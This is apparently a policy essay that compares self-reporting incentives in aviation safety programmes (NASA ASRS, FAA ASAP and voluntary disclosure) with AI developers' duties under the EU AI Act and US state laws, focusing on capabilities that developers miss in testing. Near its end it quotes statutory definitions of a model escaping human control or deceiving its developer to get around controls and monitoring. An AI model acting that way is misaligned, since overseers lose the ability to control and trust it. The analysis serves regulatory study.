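In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, announced that he would end what he called "blanket immunity" and keep only the anonymity of the reports. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also thought the FAA would lose little if people stopped reporting, because its regional directors had told him the reports contained no significant information they didn't already have.

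Pilots, controllers and Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, all objected. Burton found that about 28% of the blocked cases were blocked because the FAA had failed to ask NASA within the 45 days. He blamed another 40% on faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. That leaves about a third for which immunity alone was responsible. The NASA managers of the system checked about 3,300 of the FAA's inquiries and found a matching report for only 175. The waiver didn't apply to 21 of those, so the FAA could have gone ahead with them.

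The two sides compromised, and the new terms took effect that July. The FAA would now waive the penalty only for the person who filed the report, and only if they could prove they had filed it within ten days. It would finish its investigation even if someone had filed a report, and could still officially find a violation. Anyone with an earlier violation since the program began was ineligible for the waiver. The FAA also added the ban on using the reports as evidence to its regulations.

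Eisenbraun expected the number of reports not to fall, because each member of a crew would now need to file one. But he thought that people with an earlier violation might stop reporting, since they had lost their protection. The FAA has since reduced this loss of protection to five years.

### What NASA removes and what the FAA waives

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (Advisory Circular 00-46F, 2021) sets out the current terms. Anyone can file a report, including pilots, mechanics, flight attendants and drone operators. NASA first checks it for crimes and accidents. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names left in. NASA removes any details from the other reports that could identify the reporter or anyone else mentioned. The reporter's name and contact details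 are on a separate strip of the form, which NASA stamps with the time and returns as a receipt without keeping a copy. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA passes it to the FAA as soon as it has removed the names.

The use limit, section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations, bars the FAA from using these reports in any enforcement action, again except for crimes and accidents. It also covers information derived from a report, so the FAA can't use one as a lead to other evidence. EPA's promise about audit reports is weaker.

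The use limit doesn't stop the FAA from acting on what it learns elsewhere, for example from a radar record. The waiver is a separate protection for that situation. The FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a license if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person lacks the competence or qualifications for the job.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of aviation law in the previous five years.
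- The person can prove having sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

Even then, the FAA may find that the person committed a violation. The finding stays on the pilot's record and rules out another waiver for five years. Filing a report doesn't count against anyone, so a pilot whose mistakes nobody else notices can report any number of them. The use limit is a regulation, but the waiver is only FAA policy, and the circular states that it does not have the force of law.

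The fourth condition used to be stricter. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, in force from 1996, the 10 days always ran from the violation. The law firm Shackelford points out that a mechanic whose error came to light weeks later could not meet that deadline. The FAA changed the rule in 2011, and the words "should have been aware" mean that people can't gain time by avoiding the evidence. Shackelford warned that nobody knew how strictly the authorities would read that phrase.

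A pilot can also get the waiver after being caught. *NASA ASRS Reports*, by a lawyer for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), gives the example of a controller who tells a pilot about a possible violation and supplies a phone number to call. The pilot can still file that evening. EPA would normally refuse a penalty reduction in such a case. The FAA is more generous because it considers filing a sign of a "constructive attitude", which it expects to prevent future violations. That is a little optimistic when the pilot files only after hearing about the possible violation from a controller. A better reason may be that the report explains why the mistake happened. A radar record may show that a plane was at the wrong altitude, but not that the pilot misread a chart.

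These terms suit individuals. A pilot often knows within minutes that something went wrong and only has to report it. An airline's violation may go unnoticed in its maintenance records for months, and filing a report doesn't end it. People who report to NASA can get the waiver without correcting anything, which would make little sense for an airline whose planes are still missing inspections.

### Do pilots report as insurance?

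AOPA's lawyer writes that pilots often file to get the waiver. This is to be expected, since a report takes little time to write and the FAA can't use it against the pilot. As an invented example, suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $30,000 in pay, and writing a report takes half an hour, worth $50. Filing is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 600 chance that the FAA will find out some other way. A pilot who files with NASA gives up nothing, unlike a company that discloses a violation to EPA.

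Defenders of the system replied in 1979 that only about 3% of the reports NASA received in a year concerned an incident that the FAA was investigating. But the people who filed the other 97% may also have wanted protection from sanctions, in case the FAA investigated.

A selfish motive needn't make a report less useful. The use limit even removes a reason to slant the story, because the FAA will never read a report with the pilot's name on it. But the motive affects which events people report. The waiver helps most when a pilot thinks he broke a rule and somebody noticed. It helps much less when the danger involved no violation, and not at all when the person acted deliberately or had another violation two years ago. The number of reports also varies by occupation. In February 2026, pilots filed 6,113 of the 8,846 reports that NASA received, and mechanics filed 260.

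### What happened when immunity changed

No careful study has examined how immunity affects reporting, but a few episodes give some indication. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA ran a program for reporting near collisions that initially included immunity. It withdrew the immunity after about a year, and according to Eisenbraun, the number of reports then fell so far that the FAA abandoned the program.

When NASA took over the reporting program in 1976, the number of reports rose about tenfold. Eisenbraun treats this as evidence that immunity encourages reporting, but the FAA had already offered to waive punishment in 1975, when few people reported. NASA's independence and the support of the pilots' and controllers' organizations probably explain more of the increase than immunity does. Immunity may be necessary to get many reports, but reporters also have to trust that they will receive it.

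The reporting system survived the narrower waiver of 1979, which critics had feared would ruin it. NASA received more than 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s and receives about twenty times as many now. Air traffic has grown a great deal since then, and people can now file online, so the increase is little help in estimating how many reports a broader waiver would have brought in.

Air traffic controllers filed 44.5% of the reports in the late 1970s, almost as many as pilots, but 3% in February 2026. The 1996 circular excluded controllers from the waiver, and the present one excludes those who are covered by a separate program of their own. Controllers probably still report, but they now seem to do so through the program that protects them.

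### Employees who report to their own company

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, airline employees report safety problems to both their employer and the FAA. The company, the FAA and usually a labor union first sign an agreement. A committee with one member from each then reviews every report and tries to reach a consensus on whether to accept it. If it can't agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) states that the FAA will take no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts. The employee may have to complete retraining or other corrective action, and loses the protection if they don't.

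The committee excludes intentional and reckless violations, and reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. It may also exclude someone who repeats a violation that the program has already dealt with. A report has no deadline if it is the only way the FAA could have learned of the event.

The FAA may use all of an excluded report as evidence if it involves crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification. If the committee excludes a report for a reason like recklessness, the FAA may use only basic facts from it, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, to start its own investigation, and it has to gather its own evidence. This limit makes reporting less risky for an employee who isn't sure whether the committee would call an action reckless.

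Employees don't always trust this arrangement. AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* mentions that American Airlines and Delta had earlier withdrawn from the program over fears that pilots would be punished for what they reported. It also covers an official audit which found that some employees wrongly thought the program was an amnesty.

The program protects employees, and a company can't use it for its own violations. In January 2026, the FAA let a corporation cover all its employees with one agreement, but still told companies to report their own violations through the disclosure program (FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to Support Corporate Safety Management*, 2026). An employee's report often reveals that the company broke a rule too. The FAA can still accept the company's disclosure of that violation, even though it first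 learned of it from the employee. Like the Justice Department's 120-day rule, this exception removes a reason for managers to discourage internal reports.

### Airlines that disclose their own violations

The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program covers airlines, repair stations, flight schools and some other certified businesses. FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) sets five conditions:

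- The company tells the FAA within 24 hours of detecting the apparent violation, and before the FAA learns of it some other way.
- The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
- It does not cast doubt on whether the company is qualified to operate.
- The company stopped the violation immediately.
- The company has a "comprehensive fix", or is developing one. This is a plan to prevent the violation from happening again, and it ends with an audit by the company of whether the plan worked.

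An FAA inspector must approve the fix, and a more senior manager must agree to accept the disclosure and later to close the case. If the company does everything it promised, the FAA takes no action. Unlike the EPA and Justice Department policies, the FAA's circular has no rule for recovering the gain from a violation, so an airline that saved money by skipping inspections can apparently keep it.

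The FAA ordinarily refuses a disclosure made during an inspection or in anticipation of one. It may then use everything in the rejected report as evidence, unless it decides that there was no violation. A company has only a day to decide whether to take that risk. Federal rules protect disclosures from public release, which gives companies more privacy than they get under EPA's policy. According to AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023), the FAA also stopped automatically copying disclosures into its enforcement database in 2015 and deleted the files that were still open there.

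The three programs compare like this:

| | NASA reports | Employee program | Company disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | NASA | Committee of company, employees and FAA | FAA inspector |
| Deadline | 10 days after the person knew or should have known | None if the FAA has no other source; otherwise at the committee's discretion | 24 hours after detection |
| If accepted | No fine or suspension, but the FAA may record a violation | No FAA action | No FAA action |
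| If the FAA already knows | Waiver still available | Committee may still accept | FAA normally refuses |
| Report as evidence | Only for crimes and accidents | Only for crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification | Yes, if the FAA rejects it |
| Must the reporter fix anything? | No | Yes, if the committee asks | Yes |

An employee can share in the company's protection if faulty company procedures caused the employee's violation and the employee immediately reported it to the company. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) describes a federal appeals case in which an individual successfully relied on the company policy.

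### Does the company program reward looking?

The FAA encourages companies to audit themselves but accepts disclosures from those without an audit program. Unlike EPA, it offers no extra reward for a systematic search. However, a separate 2015 regulation requires large airlines to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks that includes confidential reporting by employees. Charter and commuter operators must have one by May 2027.

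Since May 2026, the FAA's *Interim Guidance for Accepting a Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026) has allowed selected operators to submit disclosures through these systems, under the same conditions and 24-hour limit. The FAA requires the search and then waives the penalty for what the search finds, which is the reverse of the EPA's approach to legally required monitoring. Whether an airline searches no longer depends on the size of the penalty reduction, though the airline still has some choice over how thoroughly it searches.

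Waiving all sanctions may not be enough to persuade an airline to report a violation, because stopping the violation immediately can cost far more than a fine. In April 2008, after a nationwide FAA audit uncovered problems at American Airlines, the airline grounded more than 350 planes until they met mandatory safety directives. It canceled 3,100 flights, stranding or inconveniencing more than 250,000 passengers.

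The FAA had ordered that audit because of a scandal at Southwest Airlines. FAA inspectors had complained to Congress that Southwest, with the agency's complicity, let at least 117 planes fly in violation of the rules. According to *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA’s Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure* (2014), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent agency, the FAA had let an airline repeatedly disclose violations of mandatory directives without making sure it had fixed the underlying problem. An airline that can do this has little reason to comply, because a disclosure costs it less than a repair. The FAA's local office had become too close to the airline to object, and the practice was exposed only because whistleblowers inside the FAA reported it.

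A government-appointed panel still wanted to keep the program after the scandal. Its report, *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues, 2008), argues that airline accidents have become so rare that regulators have to learn from the small failures that precede them, which usually only the people involved know about. The panel recommended that the Inspector General check whether the FAA follows its own conditions for accepting disclosures.

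The Inspector General's 2014 audit found that many of the weaknesses remained. Since 2008, 98% of large airlines had used the program. The auditors visited 10 airlines and the FAA offices that oversee them, and examined 110 disclosures. In 77 of these, inspectors had recorded no details of any follow-up. In 42, the file lacked enough information to show that the fix was in place and working. Three of the airlines had done none of the required audits of their own fixes. One airline missed an inspection of an aircraft's battery, promised to upgrade its tracking system, failed to finish the upgrade, and then missed another inspection.

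Repeat violations were also hard to spot. A new inspector accepted three disclosures from a major airline about flights with too few flight attendants before realizing that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones. At 8 of the 10 offices, inspectors said they relied on memory to notice such patterns, although several offices had high staff turnover. The FAA has since added a section for root causes to its online form, and a 2012 law requires it to check whether a violation with the same causes has come up before. A 2015 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General found similar weaknesses in a separate disclosure program for hazardous cargo.

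The 2014 audit also found that airlines had discovered most of the violations they disclosed through internal audits, employee reports and analysis of maintenance and operations data. Airlines were therefore looking for violations, but nobody has compared how much they looked before and after the FAA began waiving penalties. Large airlines have strong reasons of their own to avoid a crash, so they might have looked as much without the waivers.

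### What the reports can and cannot measure

The reports have led the FAA and others to correct specific hazards. Eisenbraun describes a controller clearing a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet near Las Vegas on a dark night in the 1970s. Worried about the mountains, the pilot asked for the minimum safe altitude at least three times before the controller told him it was 4,800 feet. This was the second such report, and after NASA raised the issue, the FAA changed its procedures there. Other early reports led to the resurfacing of a runway that was slippery when wet and to corrected charts. These changes are hard to reconcile with the claim by Bond's regional directors that they learned nothing new from the reports.

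NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts since 1976, about one for every 280 reports. It also credits the reports with considerable influence on the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which forbids crews from doing anything unnecessary during critical parts of a flight. NASA makes these claims about its own reporting system in an article celebrating the system's 50th anniversary, and admits that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

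One report is enough to show that a hazard exists, and a few dozen may show how it usually comes about, but reports can't show how common it is. NASA receives about twenty times as many reports as in the late 1970s, but flying has not become twenty times as dangerous. Report counts are also unreliable for comparing types of event. If pilots report wrong altitudes more often than fatigue, that may be because controllers can see a wrong altitude on their screens, so pilots have more reason to report it.

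Trends are just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs an employee reporting program shared by many small operators. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. If employees reported a fifth of all events in January, with one report for each, there were 1,050 events that month. The June figure could then mean that events had fallen to 730 at the same reporting rate, or that there were still 1,050 and employees reported only 14% of them. The foundation lists better safety, the season and lower participation as possible causes. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* calls the year's decline encouraging, but adds that the foundation will watch for "reporting fatigue".

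A disclosure count for a single airline is ambiguous in the same way. Over five years, one airline in the 2014 audit disclosed 31 violations of the rules on flying with equipment out of order. It may have broken those rules more often than its rivals, or it may have been better at detecting its own violations. To find out which, the FAA would have to inspect a random sample of flights at each airline and compare the violations it found with those the airlines had disclosed.

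## The EU AI Act: duties to notify, and fines without a leniency rule

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose AI models must notify the European Commission, keep assessing the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). But neither the Act nor the Commission's procedural rules guarantee a smaller fine for a developer that reports its own violation.

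### How a test result changes a model's legal status

The stricter duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so a model that matched the leaders in March may be well behind them by September. To decide whether a March test was wrong, the Commission would have to compare what the model could really do with what the leading models could do in March, and the developers of those models may also have tested them too weakly.

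The Act's presumption, which applies above 10²⁵ training operations, avoids this comparison at first. Computation spent on evaluating a model doesn't count toward the threshold, so a developer can't cross it by testing more.

Suppose a developer used twice that amount. It must notify the Commission, but it can argue in the notification that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The developer bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if it hasn't finished training. The Commission doesn't accept a capable model's safeguards as a reason for an exemption. In March the Commission accepts the developer's argument, and the stricter duties end when the Commission informs the developer. In September the developer tests the same model with a much larger token budget and finds that it already matched the leading models in March.

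The developer then has to notify the Commission again. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this duty comes with every acceptance and applies if it emerges that the decision rested on "substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information". The Commission can then reverse its decision, but it hasn't made clear whether the stricter duties would reach back to March. The guidelines state that the model "becomes" one with systemic risk on reversal, which suggests that the duties would not be backdated. If the Commission had originally rejected the argument, they would have applied from the moment the model met the condition. A developer with a weak March test could therefore escape six months of duties that a more careful developer would have had to meet, and only a fine could remove that advantage.

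The duty to notify is less clear for a developer that used slightly less than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can add benchmarks to the classification rules through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Until it does, its guidelines treat only computation as a trigger for notification, either the 10²⁵ threshold or a related one for companies that modify somebody else's model. Under the guidelines, a September test showing that the smaller model matches the leaders creates no duty to notify. The Act's wording suggests a wider duty, since the European Commission's *Article 52* page refers to models with high-impact capabilities, however much computation went into them. The summary on the same page mentions both the compute threshold and high-impact capabilities. Neither the summary nor the guidelines are binding, and a court could adopt the wider reading.

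If the guidelines are right, the developer has good reason to keep quiet. If the Commission finds out, it can designate the model, and the duties begin when the Commission informs the developer. In the earlier worked example, where the duties cost $10 million and the chance of outside detection was 20%, volunteering the result would cost the developer $10 million and silence would cost $2 million on average. Leniency can't close that gap, because there is no fine for the Commission to reduce. The Commission might still argue that the duties applied as soon as the model had the capabilities, but it would have to prove that without the presumption.

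A delegated act on benchmarks doesn't seem close. An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass it in the following months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). If the threshold stays the same, more developers will have reason to contest their classification with test results, and more of those results will later turn out to be wrong.

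Benchmarks may not detect the abilities that matter most here. One proposal, in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, combines scores on tests of general ability, such as science questions, mathematics and short programming tasks. A model could score the same on those tests before and after its developer discovered that it was good at breaking into networks.

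### When the two weeks begin

A developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". Legislators had computation in mind, reasoning that a company plans its computation before training starts and can therefore know in advance that it will cross the threshold. The European Commission expects developers to estimate the total computation before the main training run, and to notify if they can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold. For computation, then, a developer that could have known is treated much like one that did know.

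Neither starting point for the two-week deadline suits a missed capability. If a developer learns in September that its model has met the requirement since March, and the two weeks began in March, its notice is bound to be late. The other starting point doesn't help, because it applies when it becomes known that a model will meet the requirement, and this model already has.

What the developer knew, or could have known, then matters mainly for the fine, because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements. If the developer missed the capability innocently, it should not be fined for the delay, provided it notifies promptly in September. If it missed the capability through carelessness, it was arguably negligent from March onward, and the Commission could count all six months against it. In effect, the two weeks begin when the developer knew or should have known. This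 is roughly the EPA's rule, but the EU reaches it indirectly, and no court has yet confirmed this reading.

The rule on renotification is vaguer. The guidelines set no deadline, and "becomes known" could mean known to one engineer or only to senior management. A cautious developer would assume it has two weeks from the first credible result.

### Duties to test again

The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarizes the duties that Article 55 of the Act adds for models with systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties last as long as the model does. The Commission treats later versions by the same developer as the same model, so a developer is still responsible for an old mistake after releasing a new checkpoint.

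The Act doesn't specify how often a developer must test again. The details are in the Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily and can use to demonstrate that they comply. Developers that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information. The code's chapter on safety, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out duties before and after release:

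- **Before release.** Signatories must elicit the model at least as well as the people who might misuse it could, for example by adapting the computation and tools available to the model or by training it further. A careless miss would probably breach this standard.
- **After release.** Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose themselves, such as a date or an increase in the model's token budget.
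- **When something changes.** They must repeat the full assessment and update their report to the AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. The examples include better evaluation methods and any other reason to think the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

The last of these duties directly covers missed capabilities. It also goes further than the other programs examined so far by requiring a developer to reconsider an old result when testing methods improve, even if nothing has gone wrong. But the duty depends on what the signatory has grounds to believe. A developer that avoids trying a new method on an old model may not have such grounds, at least until others publish results for similar models.

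A separate duty to update the report every six months doesn't necessarily fill this gap. It applies to a signatory's most capable models, but not if their capabilities haven't changed since the last report. A capability that earlier tests missed may not have changed at all, so the developer in the example could in good faith skip the update that would have given it a chance to discover the mistake.

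The deadlines are loose as well. Signatories should finish an update within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the reason for it, and must give it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. An update counts as confirmed once it has passed the company's own approval procedure, so a slow procedure postpones the deadline.

Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they decide that a model's risks are acceptable. The margin should allow for under-elicitation and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This is sound practice, because a developer whose tests were far off last year should trust them less this year. But a developer that admits a missed capability may therefore have to add safeguards earlier to its next model, even if the Commission waived the fine.

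The code also makes outside detection more likely. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could therefore discover a missed capability before the developer does, which gives the developer a reason to look even without a discount. The code makes an exception for models no riskier than one the developer has already assessed. If that assessment missed something, the exception could spread the mistake to other models.

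### Incidents and their deadlines

The code has much stricter deadlines for serious incidents. A signatory must send a first report to the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

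A developer that discovers a missed capability has had at most a near miss, which the code defines as a situation that could have led to a serious incident but didn't. A near miss can require an updated report, but it has no deadline of its own. The developer in the example would have five days to report a break-in by its model, but no fixed deadline for reporting that the model had been able to carry one out since March.

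The code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission may still use the report as evidence, so this protection is weaker than a use limit. The protection also doesn't mention corrected test results, and the AI Office's system for submitting documents has no category for them. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists notifications, requests for reassessment, incident reports, safety reports and the compliance reports of companies that haven't signed the code. A developer would have to send a correction as a new notification or an updated safety report.

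### What the size of the fine depends on

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

Other businesses that break the Act, such as companies that sell or use high-risk AI systems, face fines from national authorities under Article 99. That article has a much longer list of factors that affect a fine, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 99 AI Act* reproduces alongside Article 101:

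| Factor | Other businesses (Article 99) | General-purpose model developers (Article 101) |
|---|---|---|
| Nature, gravity and duration | Yes | Yes |
| Intent or negligence | Affects the amount | Required for any fine |
| Whether the company reported the infringement itself | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Cooperation with the authority | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Steps taken to reduce the harm | Yes | Not mentioned |
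| Money gained from the infringement | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Commitments under a code of practice | Not mentioned | Yes |

An employer that misuses a high-risk system can therefore point to its own report when the authority sets the fine. An EU institution can too, since Article 100 lists the same factor. Developers of the most powerful models can't, although their violations are the hardest for outsiders to detect. The Act's introductory recitals give no reason for the difference. The recital on fines for model developers mentions only proportionality and time limits.

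Reporting could still lower a developer's fine indirectly, by shortening the infringement. If the developer in the example adds safeguards and notifies the Commission in September, the infringement will have lasted six months. If it does nothing and an evaluator exposes the problem two years later, the infringement will have lasted two and a half years. But taking duration into account rewards stopping a violation more than disclosing it. A developer that adds the safeguards in September and tells nobody ends the most dangerous part of the infringement and leaves only the failure to notify.

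Article 101 also sets a higher maximum fine for false information. Model developers face up to 3% of turnover, the same as for their other violations, while the maximum for giving national authorities incorrect or misleading information is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. But the ban on misleading information appears in the same sentence as the duty to answer the Commission's requests, so it may not cover what a developer volunteers in a notification. If it does, the March test results themselves could lead to a fine, provided the developer was at least negligent.

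### What follows a self-report

On July 20, 2026, the European Commission adopted detailed rules for its investigations in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). They cover evaluations of models, the opening and closing of cases, access to the file and time limits, but they contain no procedure for leniency or settlement. A company also has no way to ask in advance how the Commission would treat a disclosure.

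A self-report could quickly lead the Commission to keep a model off the market. It can order this as an interim measure before opening a case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first examination finds an apparent infringement. A developer that reports a dangerous ability together with a missed notification may be supplying the evidence for both conditions. For a leading model, losing European sales for a few months could easily cost more than the fine, and in the theoretical model discussed earlier, such costs make a developer less willing to look for dangerous abilities. The power is still justified, because a model that turns out to be dangerous may need to come off the market no matter who found the problem.

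The Commission can reopen a closed case if its decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. A developer that used poor tests to persuade the Commission to drop a case therefore risks having it reopened if better tests contradict them.

The rules don't prevent the Commission from using a self-report to prove the infringement it describes. Documents that a company supplies voluntarily can enter the case file, and by supplying them the company agrees that the accused developer may get access. This matters less for a developer that reports itself, which would mostly be looking at its own papers, than for outside evaluators, whistleblowers, and developers whose documents become evidence against another company. In most cases only outside lawyers and experts see the unredacted file, and they may use it only for cases under the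 AI Act, so private plaintiffs can't simply take a confession from it.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing, the five years start when it stops. If the developer notifies in September 2027, the failure to notify ends then and the Commission has until September 2032. The five years do not start while the developer conceals what it found. A formal request for information or the opening of a case restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. This is a real though modest incentive to report, since only a developer that comes forward eventually knows it can no longer be fined.

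The Commission's powers to detect missed capabilities are much stronger than the incentives it offers developers to report them. It can demand the same access to a model that the developer's own employees have, including access to the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It can also require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer can't see what the Commission is testing. In the enforcement model discussed earlier, a higher chance of outside detection worked better than a higher fine. But the Commission's powers raise that chance only if the AI Office uses them, and the experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter said in 2025 that the office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff.

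### What the Commission could still offer

The Commission has some freedom to reward a developer that reports itself, since Article 101 allows fines without requiring them. If it does impose a fine, it must consider proportionality and appropriateness. A self-report plausibly bears on both, and on gravity, because breaking a rule is less serious when the developer corrects the breach instead of hiding it. The Commission need not count a self-report, because legislators listed self-reporting in Articles 99 and 100 and left it out of Article 101, apparently on purpose. But nothing in Article 101 forbids counting it, so the omission seems a weak objection to a developer's request for leniency.

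Binding commitments are another possible route to leniency. Under Article 93(3), a developer in talks with the AI Office can offer measures to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The Commission must also take such commitments into account when it sets a fine. The developer in the example might offer to add safeguards and retest all its older models. This could suit a missed capability well, because the developer would get leniency in exchange for more testing. But a developer that the Commission caught could make the same offer, so this route doesn't reward coming forward.

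Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer's implementation of commitments under the code may reduce its fine. A developer that updates its report after finding a missed capability is doing what the code requires, and could claim credit for it. But the miss may also show that the developer broke the code's rules on elicitation.

For the first year, the Commission promised to treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented the whole code as acting in good faith, but that promise ended on August 2, 2026. The guidelines describe the AI Office's approach as "collaborative, staged, and proportionate". The office expects proactive reporting, but the guidelines offer no reward for it, and the Commission has published no leniency policy for AI developers. The Commission's tone has since hardened. After several incidents with AI agents, a spokesman said on September 11 that companies should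 "get their house in order", and that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission may open its first cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, as early as December 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The Commission could write such a policy without changing the Act, as it has done for cartels. The EU regulation on cartel fines requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and doesn't mention self-reporting either. But the Commission published a leniency notice, last replaced in 2006, that offers full immunity from fines to the first company to provide the necessary evidence. The next company gets 30% to 50% off its fine, the one after that 20% to 30%, and any others up to 20%. The Commission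 acknowledges in the notice that companies may rely on it. Developers deciding whether to report under the AI Act have no such notice to rely on.

A discount is less effective when developers have to guess whether they will get it. In the earlier worked example, a guaranteed 75% discount cut the cost of reporting a known miss to $35 million, against $62 million for concealing it. If the developer thinks it has only an even chance of getting that discount, reporting costs $72.5 million on average, so it conceals the miss. Reporting is cheaper only if the developer puts the chance above 64%. The Commission could therefore intend to treat self-reports generously and still receive few of them, because it hasn't told developers what they would get.

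## State AI laws and federal proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed a safety law for the most advanced AI models, but three states have. California's SB 53 already applies, and New York's RAISE Act and parts of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents". A developer that discovers in its laboratory a capability its earlier tests missed probably has no incident to report. It may still have broken its own framework or made a false statement, and none of the three laws offers a smaller penalty for admitting it.

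### Frameworks, reports and penalties

All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to do so.

A large developer's framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that a model contributes to by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. The framework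 must also describe the developer's capability thresholds and how it tests for them, but the state sets neither the thresholds nor the tests.

A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

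The New York and Illinois laws copy much of this. The table draws on the California text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
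| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
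| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The New York and Illinois deadlines start in much the same way as EPA's 21-day deadline. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these developers. The state's framework requirement also starts in 2028.

### Whether a missed capability is a critical safety incident

The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of these:

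- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

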